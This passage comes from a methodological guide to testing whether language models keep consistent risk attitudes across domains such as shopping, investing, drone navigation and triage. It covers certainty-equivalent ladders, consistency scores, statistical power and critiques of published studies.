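where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two. It ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. Even a factor of 15 may not alter the choice. A model that prefers A by 1,000 to 1 will still nearly always pick it at 67 to 1, but a model that was evenly split would now pick one option 94 percent of the time. A ladder locates the point where a model is evenly split, so this weakness matters a great deal there.

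A model's bias toward a particular letter also matters most when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster argue in their main text that this bias has no economic consequence because it decides the choice only when the portfolios are identical, but the results in their appendix contradict this. For the seven open models, they counted how often a model picked the same letter in both layouts, which means that position decided the outcome. This happened in 14 percent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of those where the two portfolios were about equally attractive. It never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, so a tester who checks for position bias with easy questions will miss it.

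#### Risk attitudes in the portfolio task

To estimate risk attitude, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

value = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

with return and standard deviation in percent. A positive β means risk aversion, and all twelve estimates were positive, from about 0.003 to 0.011. This range is wide enough to matter. Take one portfolio with a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and another with 10 and 30. The riskier one adds 5 to the return and 875 to the term in brackets, so a model should prefer it if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. By the published estimates, eight models would prefer the riskier portfolio. Ministral 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o would prefer the safer one.

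Some of those preferences are very weak. The fitted formula implies that Llama 3.1 8B would pick the safer portfolio only about 53 percent of the time, while Gemma 4 would pick the riskier one about five times in six. A tester who records only the majority answer will confuse a model's risk attitude with its decisiveness.

Rewording changed some of the estimates a lot. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact table instead of sentences, β for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, moving it from the second most risk-averse of the seven open models to the least. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, while Gemma 4's hardly changed. If a tester had used sentences for one domain and the table for another, Llama would have seemed to have quite different attitudes to risk in the two domains.

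If a model reasons before choosing, its first token no longer holds the answer, so a tester can't simply read the choice from that token's logits. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias towards one letter grew in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias had multiplied the odds of the first option by about 1.2, and with reasoning it multiplied them by about 14. Estimated risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two. But Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens complied better with the standard axioms of rational choice under risk. Buchanan and Foster's main results come from one-token answers, so they are a poor guide to how a model chooses after reasoning at length. A tester should run Dana's offers with reasoning on and off, report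 the results separately, and give more weight to the setting the deployed model will use.

### Dividing a budget

In a budget task, the model splits a sum between two items at changing prices. Each answer is a point on a scale, so it gives more information than a choice of A or B. Chen and colleagues' 2023 study of GPT-3.5-Turbo is an early example, with tasks in four domains. One domain used risky assets and another used meat and tomatoes. In the other two, the model divided 100 points between money now and money in a month, or between itself and a stranger. The researchers ran the 25 tasks in each domain 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in all, and also gave the tasks to 347 people.

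Each set of 25 decisions received a score from 0 to 1 for how well a single set of preferences could explain it. A score of 0.95 means that a single set could explain the decisions if the tester allows for about 5 percent of the budget being wasted. The table gives average scores. In the third column, prices appear as points per unit instead of units per point, and in the fourth, the model picks from eleven ready-made splits.

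| Domain | GPT-3.5-Turbo, standard format | Prices restated | Eleven fixed options | People, standard format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | 0.980 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.985 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.967 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | 0.963 |

In the standard format, the model scored almost the same in every domain. Its score fell a lot in the other two formats, while people's scores fell by less. When the prices were restated, the model stopped adjusting its spending to them in any sensible way. In the social domain, it even tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become more expensive.

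These scores can't show whether the model had the same risk attitude in every domain. Suppose one asset pays out if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, and each point buys $1 of the first or $2 of the second. A chooser who cares only about the average payoff puts all 100 points on the second asset and gets $200 or nothing. A chooser who wants no risk puts 67 points on the first and 33 on the second, and gets about $67 either way. Each could follow their own rule at all 25 prices and score a perfect 1, so a model could use the first rule in one domain and the second in another and still score perfectly in both. Andrews explains that the test checks only for consistency within each context, whatever the chooser's objective. He adds that a test with two goods and a relatively small number of budgets is fairly easy to pass.

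Chen and colleagues also estimated the model's preferences in each domain, and here the results were similar. The parameter that governs how strongly the model shifts towards the cheaper item was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four. But the parameter means something different in each domain: tolerance of risk, willingness to have money arrive unevenly over time, acceptance of inequality, and how well tomatoes substitute for meat. The similar values don't show that the model has a single attitude across domains, since we wouldn't expect a person to have the same value for all of these.

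A simpler explanation is that the model used the same arithmetic in every domain. When the two items have equal weights, splitting the points in proportion to what each point buys produces a parameter of exactly 0.5. If a point buys $2 of one asset and $1 of the other, that rule gives them 67 and 33 points, whatever the items are. The rule could also break down when the prices are inverted. For that case, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on the midpoint because "50-50 split" is a common phrase in texts about dividing things. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but both are reasons to distrust budget tasks as a measure of risk attitude unless the tester also varies the format.

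### An agent in a simulated shop

The methods so far give the model a complete question. A shopping agent has to open pages, read them and click, which is closer to how people use such systems. For *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built software that edits a website's pages before an agent sees them. They gave agents based on 17 models two product pages in separate browser tabs and told them to add the better product to the cart. Each trial ended when the agent added a product to the cart or after ten actions.

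The main experiment used 50 pairs of similar products. The two products in each pair came from the same category, their ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive one cost at most 50 percent more. The researchers added one of ten messages, called *nudges*, to the first product, the second, or neither. The nudges included "This product is a best seller!" and a statement that the product was a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. They then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after editing the pages so that the prices matched too. In total, they ran more than 80,000 trials.

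The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that an agent picked a product, for four of the models. The last row comes from 30 people who made 50 choices each.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 9.7 |
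| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | – |

Higher ratings raised the chance of selection by 34 to 81 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. Many of the models seem to have compared ratings first and used price only when the ratings were equal, though Claude Sonnet 4 did not follow this pattern. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first product it saw, regardless of the features in the table. Most other models chose the second product more often when the ratings were equal. People responded weakly to everything, and only the nudge had a statistically significant effect, 9.9 percentage points in the original pairs.

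Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased, which is fair for the order effects but less so for the ratings. The instructions named no preferences, and a higher rating is some evidence of a better product, so an agent that follows ratings may be choosing sensibly. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" also changes what the customer receives. The size of the response is more worrying than its direction, particularly because the agents seemed to react to which product was cheaper or better rated and much less to how large the difference was. An agent like that might take Dana's sure rebate whether it was $5 or $95, and would then have no certainty equivalent to measure.

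When the instructions said that the user highly values experts' recommendations, the agents almost always followed those recommendations, and price and rating mostly stopped mattering. Hints about the purpose of a purchase can have a similar effect. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose the premium option 248 percent more often when the purchase was described as a special treat instead of a normal one, and 36 percent more often when it was paid for with a gift card instead of a checking account. A tester who puts Dana's offers in a simulated shop should therefore describe Dana and her reason for shopping exactly as in the broker's version, and leave ratings and sales messages off the page.

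These experiments contain no gambles, so they don't measure risk attitude. But a tester could easily put Dana's two rebates on separate pages of the same kind of shop, and her two gains on separate pages of a mock brokerage. The tester could then record which page the agent opened first, whether it opened both, and whether it finished. An agent that never reads the second offer hasn't chosen between the two, so its click shouldn't count as a preference for the first.

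### Whether stated preferences predict actions

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles a model states in answer to general questions from the pattern of its decisions in detailed scenarios. Economists make the same distinction between people's *stated* and *revealed* preferences, because people often report what they think they should want. Asking a model how careful it is with clients' money yields a stated preference. A ladder yields choices, which are better evidence, but they have no consequences. The agent in the shop at least acts on its choice, though in a simulation.

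Consistent answers to hypothetical choices don't guarantee matching behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies, and fitted a single ranking to each model's choices in each area. The rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, but this shows only that a model's hypothetical choices predict its other hypothetical choices. The paper's central claim is that preferences measured this way can fail to work as incentives when the model is given a task.

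*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether a model's answers predict its actions. It fitted each model's preferences to its answers in an elicitation task and used them to predict the outcomes of games the model then played. It compared only the last round of each game, so planning for later moves can't explain a difference. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. For the partner's payoff and for effects on the environment, the size of the error depended on the game and the model. Dana's offers are also about money, although there the model chooses for someone else.

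A tester can check a ladder against actions without repeating all 19 questions. If the ladder gives a model a certainty equivalent of $42 in the shop, an agent should nearly always take the scratch card over a sure $30 and a sure $55 over the scratch card. The tester also has to run this check at the broker, because a mismatch matters only if it differs between the two. If the agent's choices imply a certainty equivalent $10 higher than the ladder's in both places, the ladder still gives the right gap between shopping and investing. If that happens only in the shop, the ladder doesn't capture a difference that customers would notice.

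## Measuring consistency

A model's certainty equivalent can differ between Dana's two stories even when the domain has no effect on it. The model may answer differently from one run to the next, or react to a change of wording that has nothing to do with shopping or investing. The ladder is also imprecise, because it shows only which two sure amounts the model switched between. A tester should attribute a gap to the domain only if it is larger than all of these errors.

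### How large a gap must be

To measure run-to-run variation, a tester repeats each question and fits a curve to the share of sure choices at each sure amount S. Mikaelson and colleagues use a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (S − CE)))

Here k is again the model's sensitivity to each extra dollar, and the curve crosses 50 percent at the certainty equivalent. The earlier example had 20 runs per question, with the model gambling 18 times against a sure $35 and once against $50. Fitting the curve to those answers gives a CE of about $42 and a k of about 0.36. If the ladder has steps of d dollars and n runs at each step, the standard error of the CE (the typical size of its random error) is roughly

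√(d / (n × k))

In this case the standard error of each CE is √(5 / (20 × 0.36)), or $0.83. The standard error of the gap between two such CEs is about $1.18, so run-to-run variation alone would produce a gap of more than $2.30 about one time in 20.

Rewording a choice often matters more. Mikaelson and colleagues tested the effect of rewording with dozens of versions of one choice over tokens. Some versions kept the information but changed its form, for example by putting the options in a table or writing like a lawyer or a game-show host. Others added a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday." For each kind of change, the researchers report the largest difference between any two CEs.

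That measure grows with the number of wordings. If CEs vary between wordings with a standard deviation of $2, five wordings will span about $4.70 on average and 40 wordings about $8.60. The tester should therefore use the same number of wordings in each domain and report that number. Some of the added sentences change the choice itself. According to one, the model's tokens convert to compute credits, and according to another, they have no use. A tester who counts reactions to such sentences as noise will set the threshold for a difference too high and miss real differences between domains.

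The step size matters most for models that switch abruptly. Suppose a model's true CE is $40.10 in the shop and $39.90 at the broker. It chooses the gamble over a sure $40 in the shop but not at the broker, so the ladder places the two CEs at $42.50 and $37.50. The measured gap is $5, though the real one is 20 cents. More runs won't reduce this error, because the model gives the same answers every time, but adding smaller steps near the point where it switches will.

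### Scoring Dana's two offers

Suppose a model chooses the scratch card over any sure rebate of up to $40, but takes the rebate when it is $45 or more. In the broker questions, it chooses the gamble over any sure gain of up to $30, but takes the sure gain when it is $35 or more. It makes the same choice in all 20 runs of each question. These answers would give the following scores.

| | Shopping | Investing |
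|---|---|---|
| Switches between | $40 and $45 | $30 and $35 |
| Certainty equivalent | $42.50 | $32.50 |
| Normalised CE | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| Risk premium | −15% | −35% |
| r, under power utility | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The *normalised CE* gives the position of the certainty equivalent between the gamble's worst outcome L and its best outcome H:

u = (CE − L) / (H − L)

For an even gamble, a u of 0.5 means risk-neutral and lower values mean risk-averse. Mikaelson and colleagues use u to compare gambles with different spreads. An even chance of $40 or $60 is always worth at least $40, so its risk premium can't sensibly fall below −20 percent, while the premium on Dana's gamble can fall to −100 percent. A premium of −20 percent therefore indicates extreme caution for the first gamble but only mild caution for Dana's. The u scale avoids this problem because it runs from 0 to 1 for both gambles.

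The last row of the table assumes that the model values x dollars at x^(1−r), a common formula in economics. The model is indifferent when CE^(1−r) = ½ × 100^(1−r), which gives

r = 1 − ln(0.5) / ln(CE / 100)

A risk-neutral chooser has an r of 0, and a higher r means more risk aversion. This measure can compare gambles with different odds, but only if the formula describes the model's preferences well. The formula implies that the risk premium, as a percentage of the stakes, stays the same when a $10 gamble is scaled up to $10 million, and several recent models don't behave that way. For two stories with the same gamble, the gap in dollars is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

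The gap is $10, or two steps. The true gap could be anywhere from $5 to $15, because each CE is only known to lie between two sure amounts. If rewording within each domain moves the CE by at most $4, the gap is larger than any of the three kinds of error, and the tester can count it as a difference between domains.

A significance test makes the comparison with run-to-run noise more formal. Mikaelson and colleagues use the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the two stories separately at each sure amount and then combines the results:

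z = Σ(a − e) / √Σv

At each sure amount, a is the number of sure choices at the broker, and e is the number expected if the story made no difference. With n runs per story and m sure choices in total at that amount, e = m/2 and the variance is v = m(2n − m) / (4(2n − 1)). The invented model's answers differ between stories only at $35 and $40. Each of those amounts adds 10 to the numerator and 2.56 to the sum under the square root, so z is 20/√5.13, or about 8.8. Researchers usually treat a z beyond 1.96 as significant.

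But a gap of one step would also have been highly significant, with a z of about 6.2, even though the real gap might be 20 cents. The test shows that the choices differ at one of the sure amounts, but it does not show that the difference is large enough to matter, so the tester also needs a rule about step size.

### What the other scores capture

#### The shift from a numeric baseline

Comparing each story with the bare gamble measures how far that story moved the model:

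shift = u(story) − u(bare gamble)

Suppose the invented model switches between $45 and $50 on the bare gamble, so its baseline is 0.475. Its shift from that baseline is then −0.05 in the shop and −0.15 at the broker. The shop's shift is a single $5 step and may not be real, so most of the $10 gap comes from the investing story.

Realistic stories often need different stakes, and then a single baseline won't do. Mikaelson and colleagues had each model choose among bare gambles with 16 combinations of average value and spread, and fitted a formula that predicts u for similar gambles:

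u = a + b·s + c·s² + d·log(EV) + e·s·log(EV)

Here, s is the gamble's standard deviation divided by its expected value, and a to e are numbers estimated for each model. The researchers drop the terms in c and e if these don't improve the fit enough. A story's shift is the measured u minus the predicted u, and they count it only if its 95 percent interval lies entirely more than half a step from zero.

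#### Rank agreement

Rank scores compare several models with each other. *Kendall's tau* uses every pair of models:

τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1) / 2)

N is the number of models, C is the number of pairs in which the same model is bolder in both domains, and D is the number in which the order reverses. (A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties.) For three or more domains, *Kendall's W* starts from each model's total rank across the domains:

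W = 12Q / (m²(N³ − N))

Here m is the number of domains and Q is the sum of the squared differences between the models' totals and the average total. W is 1 if every domain ranks the models identically. Unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m, so a W of 0.33 across three domains is not evidence of agreement.

As with the rankings of Ann and Ben, a shift shared by every model doesn't affect τ or W. If every model's CE is $10 lower when investing, their order is unchanged, so both scores are still 1.

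Rank scores are also unreliable when there are few models. Two unrelated rankings of four models agree perfectly by chance one time in 24. If one of six models moves from most cautious to boldest while the other five keep their order, 5 of the 15 pairs reverse and τ falls from 1 to 0.33. One of the six models in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* moved this way. The tester should report τ both with and without such a model, since leaving it out after seeing the results makes the rest look more consistent.

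#### The share of variance explained by the story

The score *η²* (eta squared) is the share of all variation in behaviour that goes with the story:

η² = variation between story averages / total variation

η² is the ratio of two sums of squared differences from the overall mean. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) used it to compare the effect of the story with that of a *persona*, a short personality description in the prompt. Their agents played three investigation games, set in a disease outbreak, an IT department and a mansion. The games had the same sequence of stages and the same kinds of action.

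η² measures the share of variation a factor explains, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. Suppose three wordings of the shopping story give CEs of $40, $42.50 and $45, and three wordings of the investing story give $30, $32.50 and $35. The story then explains 86 percent of the variation. If the wordings instead give $32.50, $42.50 and $52.50 for shopping and $22.50, $32.50 and $42.50 for investing, the story explains only 27 percent, although the average gap between the stories is still $10. Comparisons between the effects of story and persona also depend on how different the chosen stories and personas are, so a tester who writes ten similar personas will find that persona hardly matters.

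#### Correlation of behaviour profiles

Multi-step tasks don't yield a certainty equivalent, but a tester can still describe what an agent does. Wang and colleagues recorded 16 features of each session, such as the share of actions spent reading documents or talking to characters. They then measured whether each persona kept a recognisable profile across the three stories. For each feature, they took the persona's average b in a story, subtracted the average μ of all personas in that story, and divided by the standard deviation σ across personas:

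z = (b − μ) / σ

The score is the correlation between a persona's 16 z-values in one story and its 16 in another, averaged over the pairs of stories. Suppose agents with a sociable persona spend 30 percent of their actions talking in one story, where the average is 20 percent, and 50 percent in another, where the average is 40 percent. If the spread between personas is the same in both stories, the persona's z-value for talking is also the same, although its agents talk much more in the second. Like rank agreement, this score is unaffected by a change that a story causes equally in all personas.

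Several of the features also overlap. Talking is measured both as a share of all core actions and as a share of information-gathering actions, so a talkative persona can match itself on more than one feature. Wang and colleagues guard against chance matches by shuffling the persona labels 1,000 times and recalculating the score. The score was above 0.33 in 5 percent of the shuffles, so a correlation of 0.3 would be weak evidence of a stable profile.

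#### The robustness score

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compare the full set of choice probabilities in two stories. Call these p and q, and let h be their average. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) measures how far apart they are:

JSD = ½ Σ p·log(p/h) + ½ Σ q·log(q/h)

robustness = 1 − JSD / log 2

The sums run over the available actions. The score is 1 when the probabilities are identical in both stories, and 0 when the model always takes one action in one story and a different action in the other. If someone picks one of the two stories at random, JSD / log 2 is the average information, in bits, that a single choice by the model gives about which story it saw.

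Suppose a model takes the sure option in 70 percent of runs at the broker and 30 percent in the shop. The average is 50 percent, so

JSD = 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.082

and the robustness score is 1 − 0.082 / 0.693, or 0.88. That sounds like a nearly consistent model, yet its usual choice is different in the two stories.

| Sure choices, shop | Sure choices, broker | Raw shift | Robustness score |
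|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 10 points | 0.99 |
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 0.95 |
| 30% | 70% | 40 points | 0.88 |
| 10% | 90% | 80 points | 0.47 |
| 0% | 100% | 100 points | 0.00 |

The score falls slowly at first because, when the model often makes both choices in both stories, one choice reveals little about which story it was given. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show which story made the model bolder. The tester should always report the raw shift beside it. With more than two stories, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use the pair that differs most, so adding stories can lower the score but never raise it. Their published scores are not directly comparable with those in this table because the researchers shrink every departure from 1 by 30 percent as a stress test.

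### Averages and easy questions

Averaging can make an inconsistent model look consistent. The invented model gives the same answer in both stories to 17 of Dana's 19 questions, so its average robustness across the ladder is 0.89. Adding questions at $1, $2 and $3 would raise the average to 0.91 without changing the model. The average depends mostly on how many questions are far from the point where the model switches answers.

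Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a model is $10 bolder as a shopper in half of the story pairs and $10 bolder as an investor in the other half, its average gap is zero. Ignoring the signs before averaging gives $10, but then noise alone produces a positive gap. With the standard error of $1.18 found earlier, a perfectly consistent model would show an average gap of about $0.94. Showing the gap for every pair of stories avoids both problems.

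Mikaelson and colleagues use a score that measures only reversals. They take the domains in which a model is clearly risk-averse or clearly risk-seeking and report the share that fall on the less common side. A model that is risk-averse in eight domains and risk-seeking in two scores 0.2. The model with the $10 gap would score 0 because it is risk-averse in both domains, so a score of 0 doesn't rule out large differences in caution.

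### Checking that the model responds to real changes

A model that always takes the sure option has a robustness score of 1, and so does one that chooses at random. Varying the sure amount along the ladder reveals both patterns, because the share of sure choices stays at 100 percent for the first model and near 50 percent for the second. Neither model therefore has a switching point to compare.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a similar check for games, though they report no results from it. They would estimate a number λ from

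P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × Δ))

where Δ is how much more the model can expect to earn by cooperating than by defecting, given an assumed belief about the other player. A λ of 0 means that payoffs don't affect the choice. Their estimate can't go below 0, so it would not distinguish a model that ignores payoffs from one that regularly picks the worse action. A tester should let the number go negative.

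A model could respond to the sure amount by comparing the numbers and skipping the rest of the story, so the tester should also change something that the story states in words. In the earlier variant, for example, Dana can lose her $200 deposit at the broker. The shop's version could add a $200 charge when the scratch card loses. The model should then take any sure gain, and if it still gambles against a sure $35 in either story, it has missed the change. If it notices the change in only one story, the original $10 gap may reflect how carefully it read each story instead of how it treats risk.

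Some ladders will give no usable certainty equivalent (CE). Mikaelson and colleagues exclude a ladder if the share of sure choices clearly falls as the sure amount rises, if the estimated CE is at the end of the range, or if the model picks a plainly worse option. These rules are sensible for estimating a CE, but excluding ladders, like discarding refusals, can hide a difference between domains, so the number of exclusions in each domain is also a result.

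### How many runs and stories

The standard error formula also gives the number of runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of g dollars at the usual 5 percent level, a tester needs roughly

n = 16d / (k × g²)

runs at each sure amount in each story. With $1 steps and a k of 0.36, a $2 gap requires about 11 runs. For comparison, Mikaelson and colleagues used 50 runs at each sure amount. Even unanimous answers leave some doubt when there are few of them, because a model that gambles 14 percent of the time would still take the sure option in all 20 runs about one time in 20.

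More runs can't make up for having only one story per domain. If w is the standard deviation of the CE between stories in the same domain, e is the standard error of each story's CE, and the tester writes M stories per domain, the standard error of the gap between domains is

√(2(w² + e²) / M)

If w is $4, one story per domain with 20 runs per question gives a standard error of $5.78. Raising the runs to 500 lowers it only to $5.66, while writing eight stories per domain with 20 runs per question lowers it to $2.04. Testers should therefore spend most of their budget on more stories. Writing the stories in pairs, with the same sentence structure in both domains, can reduce the error further because much of the wording effect cancels out.

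Every CE and every gap needs a confidence interval. A *bootstrap* can supply one by simulating new answers from the observed shares many times, recalculating the score each time, and taking the range that covers the middle 95 percent of scores. The method fails when a model answers each question the same way every time, because every simulated batch is then identical and the interval has no width. When Mikaelson and colleagues use a bootstrap to measure stability, they avoid this by moving the shares slightly towards 50 percent. For single CEs they use a different interval, which stays almost a full step wide when a model switches abruptly. The tester should also calculate an interval for the gap itself, because the intervals of two CEs can overlap even when the gap between them is significant.

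Testing many domains produces false alarms. Five domains make ten pairs, and if the tests were independent, a perfectly consistent model would have a 40 percent chance of showing at least one significant gap at the 0.05 level. *Holm's correction* reduces this risk by using stricter thresholds. The tester orders the p-values (the chance of a difference at least this large if the story had no effect) from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. The tester stops at the first p-value that fails and treats the remaining gaps as not significant. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first gap is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.05/2.

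Mikaelson and colleagues apply this correction separately to each model's set of comparisons. That is right for judging one model, but across nine models the chance of at least one false positive is still up to 37 percent if the models' errors are independent. A claim that at least one model's choices change with the domain therefore needs a correction across all the models' comparisons.

### What to report

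A reader needs the following to judge a test of consistency:

- the full text of every story and of the bare gamble, with the results of the checks that they match
- the exact model version, temperature and reasoning setting, and the number of runs and stories
- the certainty equivalent in each domain and the gap between them, in dollars, with confidence intervals
- the ladder's step size, and how far repeated runs, rewording and option order moved the CE within each domain
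- the shift of each story from the numeric baseline
- the raw choice shares beside any summary score, and the gap for each pair of stories beside any average
- refusals and excluded ladders, counted separately for each domain
- how the model responded when the payoffs really changed
- the number of comparisons made, including those that found nothing, and the correction used

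## Studies that rank models by risk attitude across tasks

The strongest evidence that models have lasting attitudes to risk comes from studies that test several models more than once and check whether the same ones take the most risk each time. Only some of these studies change the domain. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* compares models in drone navigation, medical triage and investing. Earlier, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire covering five domains. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, mostly tested decisions about money and varied how they measured risk attitudes. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses only poker, with varying opponents and stakes.

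| Study | Models | What changed between tests | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* | 6 | Domain, payoffs and available actions | Sequence of steps |
| Zeng and colleagues | 12 | Domain and activity | Rating scale |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 50 | Measuring method and size of stakes | Domain, mostly finance |
| Rong and colleagues | 6 | Opponents, forced bets and stacks of chips | Domain and measuring method |

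None of these studies uses matched choices across domains, so they can show whether the models' risk ranking stays the same across tasks, but not whether the story around a choice changed a model's certainty equivalent.

### Drones, patients and portfolios

The first study tries to separate how dangerous a situation seems to a model from what the model does about it, much as Weber and colleagues did with people.

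In the drone task, a model steers across a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns while a hidden wind pushes the drone along its row. Each step uses 1 percent of the battery, and hitting a wall uses another 2 percent. After the flight, the model rates the danger of the environment from 0 to 100. The researchers then compare its moves in windy steps, counting moves up or down as cautious corrections and moves right, towards the goal, as bold.

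In the triage task, the model monitors a simulated patient's vital signs for up to 12 steps, rates the patient's risk from 0 to 100, and assigns an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). A more urgent level counts as more cautious. In the investing task, the model receives 60 recent price changes for each of three assets, rates the market's risk, and divides a portfolio among the assets. A large share in the most volatile asset counts as bold.

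Six models did each task 100 times under varying conditions, and 100 people did all three tasks. The researchers placed every action in one of five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). For each model in each task, they fitted

log-odds of category *k* or lower = θₖ − βx

where x is the reported danger divided by 100, θₖ sets the threshold for each category, and β describes how strongly the model's actions respond to danger. The fitted equation gives an average category E(x) at every level of danger. The model's attitude score is the area under that curve:

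attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

If a model's average category falls in a straight line from 5 when it reports no danger to 1 when it reports maximum danger, its score is 3. A bolder model has a higher curve and a higher score.

Most models responded similarly each time the researchers repeated the same conditions. For similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common category 99.7 percent of the time, averaged over the three tasks. Grok 4 was the least repeatable, at 80.3 percent on average and 66 percent in triage.

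### Testing the claim of a stable order

The table lists the models in each task from the most cautious to the boldest.

| Rank | Drone navigation | Triage | Investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most cautious) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
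| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 (boldest) | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |

Without Grok 4, the other five models rank in the same order in all three tasks, so Kendall's W is 1.00 (p = 0.017). With all six models, τ is 1.00 between triage and investing (p = 0.003), but only 0.33 between navigation and each of the other two tasks (p = 0.469). The ranks in the table give a W of 0.62 for all six models. Unrelated rankings would average a W of 0.33, and the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the three tasks' rankings of all six models don't agree significantly.

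Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results favours the claim, but chance is still a poor explanation for the order of the other five. Three unrelated rankings would put five given models in the same order one time in 14,400. Allowing for the freedom to drop any one of six models raises that to at most one time in 2,400. (Even this is somewhat generous, because the researchers might have found other patterns just as notable.)

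The paper argues that measuring a model's risk attitude in one domain helps to predict it in others. But a developer who had tested Grok 4 only as a drone pilot would have expected it to be the boldest investor of the six models, and it was the most cautious. Six models are too few to show how common such exceptions are. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of exceptions would run from under 1 percent to 64 percent.

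The drone score may partly explain the reversal. The wind pushes the drone along its row, so moving up or down can't undo the drift. The start and the goal are also in the same row, so the drone mainly needs such moves to get around walls. A direct route can therefore look like boldness, and wandering like caution. This can't fully explain the reversal, though, because a meaningless score would be unlikely to put the other five models in the same order as the other tasks do.

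#### What else could produce the order

Models could also keep the same order across tasks because each uses the danger scale in its own way. Suppose two models give every patient the same urgency level, but the second rates the danger 20 points higher wherever the scale allows. If the first follows the straight line described above, it scores 3.0. The second scores about 3.7 because it takes the same actions at a higher reported danger. This reflects a real difference in attitude if the second model judges the patients to be in more danger. But if it just tends to use high numbers, it will look bold in all three tasks without taking any more risk.

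The timing of the ratings adds to this problem. A model rates the drone's environment only after flying through it, so a flight with many collisions could raise the rating. In the investing task, the model gives the rating and the allocation in the same reply, and may adjust one to match the other. Each model also completed 30 trials under each of several fixed conditions. Comparing the models' actions in those trials, without the ratings, would show whether the models' ranking depends on the danger scale.

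Alternatively, some models may come closer than others to maximising expected value in every task. Ruling this out requires a different kind of test.

#### Why the same rank can hide different levels of caution

In all three tasks, the model observes, rates the danger and then acts, but the payoffs differ. A reckless pilot runs out of battery, while a triage nurse who underrates a patient's condition incurs a larger penalty than one who overrates it. The investing prompt doesn't include a payoff. So there is no common unit for comparing how much a model gave up for safety in each task.

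The scores can't provide such a unit either, because the researchers defined boldness in two of the tasks relative to what the participants did. They pooled the drone trials and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into five groups, then did the same for the portfolios. If nobody had put more than 10 percent of a portfolio in the most volatile asset, the boldest group would still have scored 5. All six models could therefore be much more cautious with portfolios than with drones without any change in their scores or ranks.

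The models' ranking by β, which measures how strongly a model responded to danger, differed across tasks. Two models could therefore swap places at particular levels of danger even if their ranking by overall attitude score stayed the same. For example, a model that is bolder on average might be the more cautious of the two with the sickest patients.

The people's attitude scores were much more widely spread than the models'. The paper suggests that training on human feedback pushes models towards an average attitude. But if the scores follow a bell curve, six people picked at random would also cover only about half the range of 100 people. People had at most 15 minutes per task, so they probably completed fewer trials than the models, and noisier estimates would spread their scores further. The paper gives no cross-task rankings for the people, the natural comparison for the models' stable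 order.

### A questionnaire across five domains

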